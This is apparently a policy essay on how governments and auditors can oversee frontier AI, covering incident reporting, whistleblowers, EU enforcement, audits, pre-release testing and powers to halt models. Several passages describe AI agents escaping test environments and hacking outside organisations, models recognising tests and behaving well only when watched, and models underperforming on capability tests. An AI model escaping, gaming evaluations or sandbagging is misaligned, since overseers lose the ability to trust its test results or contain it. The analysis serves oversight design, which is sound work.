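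Aviation has a good way of collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has taken confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the people who committed them report them promptly. AI developers might likewise report an agent that almost escaped if reporting it did not put them at risk of a fine. The public would have to accept that some careless companies would go unpunished.

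### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before officials do. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times found OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Protecting people who take such concerns to the authorities places little burden on a well-run company, so it is one of the easiest measures to justify.

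SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This may exclude a network engineer who notices strange traffic, or a researcher who trains models, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". California's general employment law protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct, but a dangerous experiment may be legal.

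An official who receives a tip from an employee still has to investigate it, and needs the company's records to do so. The employee may have seen only part of what happened, be mistaken, or have a grievance.

### The EU's first requests for documents

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers, describes the requests from their side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the office very cooperative until then. He warns that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests.

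In his account, the office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, drafted the required documentation and appointed a representative. The provider should also have signed the code of practice or complied with its three chapters in some other way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer.

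This improves on publication because a company can no longer choose what to show. But officials still need to know what to ask for, because a company can answer every question truthfully without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about. The AI Office has tried to fill this gap by opening channels for whistleblowers, complaints and businesses that build on other companies' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models.

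The summer's incidents may show how far the office's powers reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

### Auditors and the White House accord

An outside auditor usually examines a company's controls rather than its model. The auditor may ask whether the monitoring system was running, who reviewed its alerts and what they did next. An auditor asking these questions could have discovered that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations.

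In the United States, the leading companies have promised to hire such auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order Trump signed that day only directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Public pressure had been growing before the accord, and in a September poll reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

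Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

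Banks organize their risk management in a similar way, but they also have supervisors who can punish them. The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

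The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the client did not write. Finding that an AI company meets its own minimum may show very little, especially if the company set the minimum low.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. They quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor who thinks the accord aims to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia is wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Jia's objection is hard to answer while the promises are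 unenforceable. The accord is still useful as a first draft of a law, since six rivals have accepted the same structure and its text allows the steps to become regulation later.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405, signed on 9 September, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. OpenAI supported the law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it because national and international auditing standards were still developing and companies might face separate ones in California. Separate standards would be a burden, although the delay gives the state time to adopt common standards if they appear.

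### Government testing

Governments are the best judges of some dangerous AI abilities because they know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they can't share with a private auditor. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure early access to advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the access period is 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order's section on frontier models (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the work to the Treasury, the War Department acting through the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA.

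Thirty days is about a third of the lead the best closed models have over the best downloadable ones. A developer would lose most of a month if it finished its own tests before handing over the model, but might lose almost no time if officials tested alongside its staff. The officials would, however, be testing an unfinished model. Infrastructure operators could use the thirty days to repair their systems, but each extra organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model.

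The order only encourages access, whereas the AI Act allows the Commission to require it. When documents are not enough to show whether the provider of a general-purpose model has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators watch what a model does in an artificial situation and infer what it would do in a real one. The inference is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but evaluators can no longer be sure that its good behaviour would continue outside the test.

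Suppose that 10 models in every 100 have a serious hidden fault. A test exposes 80% of the faulty models and passes all the sound ones. Of the 92 models that pass, 2 are faulty, so passing the test reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that faulty models recognise the test 90% of the time and behave well when they do. The test then exposes only 8% of the faulty models, so about 99 models in 100 pass, and about 9 of those are faulty. A developer can still truthfully report that its model passed, but passing now reduces the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9%.

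When a model suspects it is being tested, tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour. If a model writes a working cyberattack, it has the ability, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Only a poor score leaves doubt about its ability, and evaluators can reduce that doubt by training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. They have no equally direct way to find out how a model would behave if it were sure nobody was watching.

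A model can also cause harm because it believes it is in a test, as Anthropic's incidents showed. Making a test more realistic reduces the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but makes it more important that the test environment has no connection to the outside world.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, but most of those records are inside the company. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator with this access could read internal discussions and see how staff classify an incident before the company decides whether to report it. In May 2026 such an evaluator might have pressed OpenAI to explain the strange traffic on its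 network, though the company's own engineers also saw it and did not realise what it meant.

Stationing evaluators at a developer is the riskiest form of checking for that developer. Evaluators would learn about training methods that rivals would pay for, and each evaluator would be another target for spies. Developers could keep the most sensitive material, such as model weights, on machines that evaluators can use but not copy from. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks, which shows that the arrangement can work in a secretive and competitive industry. They also rotate their examiners, because people who spend years alongside a bank's staff may come to share the staff's point of view.

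Rosenbacke and colleagues would call evaluators independent only if the company neither pays them nor has authority over them, though the evaluators may work in its building. They also point out that outsiders in most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The value of the two companies' offers therefore depends on who employs the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes.

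### The failures at Boeing and Enron

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers.

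In 2020, a US House committee that had investigated the crashes reported that several of the employees acting for the FAA had known about a troubling simulator test, and none of them had told the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing itself considered potentially catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

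The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had all the access that an AI evaluator could want, but they worked for the company they were checking. The FAA also relied so heavily on Boeing that key officials did not know how powerful MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, had become during development. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA approval over the individuals who do this work and banned manufacturers from interfering with them. An AI regulator will have to delegate too, because the laboratories employ so many of the experts, so it needs enough expertise of its own to recognise when the information it receives is incomplete.

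Arthur Andersen was a separate firm from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. Enron hid large debts in partnerships it left off its balance sheet and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners in Houston who managed the account. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

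The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of listed companies from selling them most consulting services. It also made an independent committee of the board, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The White House accord includes a similar committee to receive the auditors' reports. But AI evaluators, unlike Andersen, depend on their clients for early access to new models, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access to the next one. Paying evaluators from a common fund would not solve this unless developers were also required to give them access.

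Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, and each new employer gains a knowledgeable person. But AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator who expects to apply to a laboratory next year has a reason to judge it leniently now. A waiting period between the two jobs would help, though it would also discourage some good people from becoming evaluators.

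### Licensing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate at which dangerous requests get past a model's safeguards, and license private verifiers to check that developers meet it. Every developer would have to hire a verifier. The verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, while the government would check the verifiers and could revoke their licences.

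Private verifiers can pay engineers more than a government can, and they can change a test without waiting for a new law. Competition should also lower the price developers pay for checks. But verifiers might compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a mortgage security to whichever credit-rating agency would give it the best grade, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The market for verifying frontier AI would be far more concentrated. If three verifiers shared the six companies in the accord equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income from those companies, whereas Enron provided less than 1% of the income of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The government could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers to developers, but the verifiers would then have less reason to compete on price.

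California has adopted part of this idea in SB 813 (text at GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on the same day as the auditor registry. The law creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems, under requirements set by the state. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Startups therefore don't have to buy assessments they don't need, but the developers with the most to hide can also opt out.

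The November proposals, on which Hadfield advised, would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and the state would set baseline standards. Developers could no longer opt out or write their own standards. Until the legislature acts, a developer can still release a model that receives a bad assessment under SB 813.

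## Powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

An unfavorable assessment of a model protects people only if someone can act on it. Stop authority is the power to prevent, pause or reverse the training, use or release of a model. A developer has this power over any model it runs itself, and sometimes uses it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. A government has stop authority only if a law provides it.

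Legal authority to delay, restrict or withdraw a model is useful only if someone can carry out the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would therefore require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but any power to stop an open-weight model has to be used before release.

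### The ladder of powers

Regulators in many industries have a ladder of powers that runs from asking a question to closing a business.

| Step | Bank supervision | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask for records of the largest loans | Ask for the results of a test for dangerous capabilities |
| Warning | List faults and set a deadline for fixing them | Tell the developer that its safeguards look too weak |
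| Order | Require better risk management | Require another test or a stronger filter |
| Restriction | Forbid new lines of business | Limit the model to vetted customers |
| Withdrawal | Revoke the bank's licence | Take the model out of use |

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that officials should start with persuasion and move to tougher measures only when a company doesn't cooperate. Most companies will fix a fault once someone points it out, and a conversation costs both sides much less than a court case. But persuasion works because the company knows officials can take tougher measures if it refuses. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million by releasing a model a month early. If officials can only issue warnings, the developer loses nothing by ignoring them, and its more careful competitors learn that they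 are losing money by being cautious.

Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only serious sanction is to revoke a licence will hardly ever use it, because politicians and judges won't let officials ruin a company over a moderate fault. Companies know this and discount the threat. The regulator therefore also needs moderate sanctions that it can use without much hesitation.

The theory assumes that officials and companies deal with each other repeatedly and have time to escalate gradually from warnings to severe measures. This assumption fits AI less well, because a developer may replace a model within months or publish its weights before a regulator issues a second warning. Where harm could be sudden or irreversible, a regulator has to be able to start with a severe measure, or at least a short suspension while it finds out more.

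### Credit Suisse

Bank supervisors rely heavily on the lower steps. In December 2023 FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, published an account of its dealings with Credit Suisse, which had been the country's second-largest bank. Since 2012 FINMA had opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal complaints and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. From 2018 to 2022 its staff carried out 108 on-site reviews and listed 382 points for the bank to fix, 113 of which they rated high or critical risks. The scandals and losses continued. Customers withdrew money on a huge scale in late 2022 and again in March 2023, and on 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency sale of the bank to its rival UBS.

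FINMA blamed the bank's managers and said that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. For example, it could not fine a bank, which would have been a lesser penalty than revoking its licence, and it asked parliament for that power. It could have revoked the licence, but that power was close to unusable because using it on such a large bank would probably have set off the panic that supervisors exist to prevent.

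More powers would not necessarily have been enough. American supervisors can fine banks, yet Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

Frontier AI could develop the same problem. As more hospitals, banks and government offices build on a model, withdrawing it does more damage and officials become less willing to order it. They therefore have reason to use the strong powers early, before many customers depend on a model, and to make developers plan how customers would manage without it. Withdrawing a model is still milder than closing a bank, because the company survives and customers can often move to an older version of the same product.

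### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Act gives the European Commission nearly the full range of enforcement powers. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can ask for documents, evaluate a model, and then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August and cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

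Under the Act, the Commission requests these measures, but a provider that refuses risks the same fine as for ignoring a request for documents. For a large company the maximum is 3% of a year's worldwide turnover, or about eleven days of sales. A hypothetical developer with €40 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, would face a fine of at most €1.2 billion. Withdrawing all its models from the EU would cost it about €670 million a month in lost sales, so after roughly eight weeks a single fine would be cheaper than obeying. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, damaged customer relations and the chance of a second fine, and few large companies would openly defy the Commission. Still, the fine is a weaker incentive to comply than the headline percentage suggests.

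The Commission does not approve models in advance. The provider decides whether its model is safe enough to sell, and officials intervene afterwards if they disagree. A European withdrawal order would also leave the model running everywhere else, so it would do little against cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks.

### What American agencies ask for before a release

Pre-release review of AI models in the United States is formally voluntary. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

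The order does set up a process for reviewing models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government's 30-day window comes before the developer gives such a model to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

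Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also stop a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

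Export law can reach this far because it treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the foreigner is in California. It gives the Commerce Department no direct authority over what American citizens use. But a company that can't quickly check the nationality of all its users has to shut everyone out, so a directive about foreigners had the effect of a recall.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details. It understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if officials applied that standard to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos also reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk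 that other available models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. The government's side is hard to assess because it published no evidence. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", which implies that officials thought there was something to fix.

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the administration's request and hoped it would not become the long-term default. The same day, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fable is the same underlying model with more safeguards, but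 Anthropic had offered it to the general public. Officials may have cleared the more powerful Mythos first because they were worried mainly about who could use the model.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got early access to frontier models. A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Information reported confusion about the rules for joining the list of trusted partners in *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

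American agencies therefore seek agreements that give them time to test a model before others get it and a say over who its first customers are. The executive order supports early testing as a voluntary arrangement but creates no power to require a say over the first customers. Export control is the only binding authority that officials are publicly known to have used to stop a model. OpenAI accepted a request shortly after a directive took its rival's models offline, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict.

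These powers need a fair procedure as well as a credible threat to use them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was choosing company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." EU courts require an official to examine the facts, hear the company and give adequate reasons. By Anthropic's account, the June directive would have had difficulty meeting the last two requirements. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

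### Britain's position

Britain's testers are well regarded, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. A British power to halt deployment could keep a model from British customers but could not stop its development.

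Even the voluntary access depends on another government. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked the two companies to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure. A statutory right to test models before they go on sale in Britain would give the companies a legal reason to refuse such a request, although they might delay the British launch instead.

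### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three bills would give the US government explicit power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stricter state laws.

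| Bill | Who tests | How the government can block a release | Can it cap growth in capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release | No direct power |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No direct power |

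MONITOR would turn the present informal approvals into a licensing system, so a safe model could be delayed if the regulator is short of staff. Under FRONTIER, a busy regulator may instead let a dangerous model through, and the lack of binding standards would make a decision to block one harder to defend. SAFE AI, which lies between the two, sets standards that every covered model must meet. It also tests models before internal use as well as before release, so it is the only one of the three that would have had government testers in place for incidents like those of 2026.

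Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the main testing duties would begin in December 2028. The other two bills depend on private verifiers, which also take time to establish. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the first version of FRONTIER, from July 2026, saying that its market for private assurance would take years to set up. That version would also have overridden some state laws immediately, leaving a gap until that market was running, but the revised bill removes this problem.

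SAFE AI's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. The Center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs such as training compute is easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, but developers can get around it by using those inputs more efficiently. If a developer may triple its training compute each year, and its researchers also learn to get three times as much out of each operation in that time, its effective computing power still grows ninefold. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but it needs an agreed measure of capability, and developers could meet it by having their models underperform on the tests.

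*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, promises due process and describes the emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger". A separate Senate draft, which John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September, would let companies challenge a blocking decision in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have.

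Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. This is possible because export control is currently very open-ended. Any statute with a proper process will limit officials in some cases where they can now act without giving reasons. The important question is whether it still lets them act quickly in an emergency.

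### Approval before use: drugs and reactors

The choice between requiring approval before release and relying on a later order matters most when the evidence is unclear. In that case, the model stays on the market if officials have to justify withdrawing it, but stays off if the developer has to justify releasing it.

American drug law has tried both. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more. The drug could not go on sale while its application was incomplete. While she delayed, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed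 more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval, and its manufacturer must show that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then tells the FDA that it plans to test the drug on people and waits 30 days, during which officials can put the trial on hold. Three phases of trials follow, growing from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA has traditionally expected two convincing trials, though one with supporting evidence can be enough. It weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use, so a cancer drug can be approved despite side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

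The American 30-day window for AI models resembles the 1938 system more than the present one, because the developer may release the model when the time runs out. It is weaker than the 1938 system because participation is voluntary and a tester with Kelsey's doubts has no legal way to extend the window.

Nuclear regulators also put the burden of proving safety on the applicant, but they accept calculated accident risks in place of trials, because nobody can run enough reactors to measure how often they melt down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires "reasonable assurance" that the public will be adequately protected, and uses as a benchmark a less than 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. The NRC also gives permission in stages. Under the newer American procedure, a company can get one licence to build and run a reactor, but it may not load fuel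 until it has shown that the finished plant passes the tests set out in the licence.

The NRC has also shown plant owners that it will use its strongest power before anyone gets hurt. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

Staged permission would suit AI well. A regulator could require approval before the largest training runs, before wide internal use and before release, with different evidence for each. The main weakness of this approach is that strong enough evidence can be hard to get. Suppose a regulator wants to know that an agent leaves its permitted environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the agent completes *n* independent test runs without leaving, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*,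 so 30,000 clean runs would be enough, which developers can manage. But if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 still means nearly 100 escapes a day. To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one a day on average, the developer would need about three million clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Drugs and reactor valves don't behave differently because they are being tested, but a model that can recognise a test might. However many clean runs such a model completes, they give less assurance than a drug trial with the same number of patients. An approval regime for AI would have to rely partly on other evidence, such as records of the model's ordinary work and proof that barriers outside the model would hold if it misbehaved.

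Requiring approval is therefore easiest to defend when a mistake cannot be undone and the dangerous ability is fairly clear, as when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with strong biological skills. It is harder to defend for a routine update to a model that the developer can switch off.

### Banning superintelligence or slowing down

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced in September 2026, would go beyond approval. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

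Both versions depend on definitions. The magazine Reason argued in November that the listed traits would make some of today's AI illegal. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a company would break a ban on self-improvement by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Developers already do both, so a broad definition would stop ordinary work, while a narrow one would leave loopholes. Drafters could avoid some of this problem by regulating a measurable condition, such as how much a human must approve before an AI system can change the next model's training. SAFE AI's clause on human oversight takes roughly that approach.

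In September, Amodei called for AI development to continue with a slower rate of improvement. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had asked in July for the means to do this. According to George Whitesides's office, their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were not yet asking anyone to use those tools.

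The usual objection to a pause is that foreign rivals would take the lead. The best downloadable models are about three months behind, so if Chinese developers kept their current pace, a year-long American pause could leave them in front for most of that year. But followers learn partly from the leaders' published methods and model outputs, so a pause would slow them somewhat too, though nobody knows by how much. A short delay carries much less of this risk. Lorica thinks coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition but calls short delays to finish safety testing a reasonable compromise.

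Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to release products more slowly may be forming a cartel. A government order or a legal exemption would deal with that. An order would also bind the company most tempted to cheat, which a voluntary agreement can't do.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had told the US government first, were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings. They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not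 announce a pause.

This was a request, unlike the June directive, and it concerned a line of research rather than a product. The case for a pause is that organisations take years to replace their cryptography. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA has urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards, but each new weakness a model finds in the meantime is one more that a spy could steal from the company.

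Shafi Goldwasser, who helped found modern cryptography, argues against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but thinks no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others could find the same weakness three months later, a year's pause would protect people for three months and leave defenders unaware of it for the other nine.

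Her argument is persuasive against a long pause but weaker against limits on who sees the results, which let the research continue and may protect the public almost as well. The NSA's suggestion of a small team is close to such a limit, but it has a serious drawback. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret. If the companies reported only to the NSA, the hospitals and banks that use the flawed code would depend on the agency to warn them.

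## Tightening and relaxing controls as risk changes

There will be less reason to keep cryptography research inside a small team once organisations have replaced the flawed code. Most AI controls are similarly useful only for a limited time. A filter that stops this year's models from helping a novice build a weapon may fail on next year's, and withholding one model's weights achieves little once people can download ten others as capable. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released smaller versions in stages, found no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model that November.

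A regulator can revise a control by formula, at set dates, or when evidence from use becomes available. A formula is fastest, but somebody has to choose what it measures. Set dates make officials review even the controls that nobody is complaining about. Evidence from use is the best reason to change a control, but it may come too late to prevent the worst harms.

### How Basel III ties capital to risk

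Basel III is a set of banking standards that central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres agreed after the 2008 crisis. It requires a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators multiply each of the bank's assets by a risk weight and add up the results. The bank must normally hold top-quality capital worth at least 7% of that total, made up of a hard minimum of 4.5% and a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer stays open but must limit its dividends and bonuses.

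Suppose a bank has €50 billion in safe government bonds, weighted at zero, and €50 billion in business loans, weighted at 100%. Its risk-weighted total is €50 billion, so it needs €3.5 billion of capital. If it sells €20 billion of bonds and lends the money to businesses, the total rises to €70 billion and the bank needs €4.9 billion. The requirement rises without an official having to notice the change and decide that the bank has become riskier.

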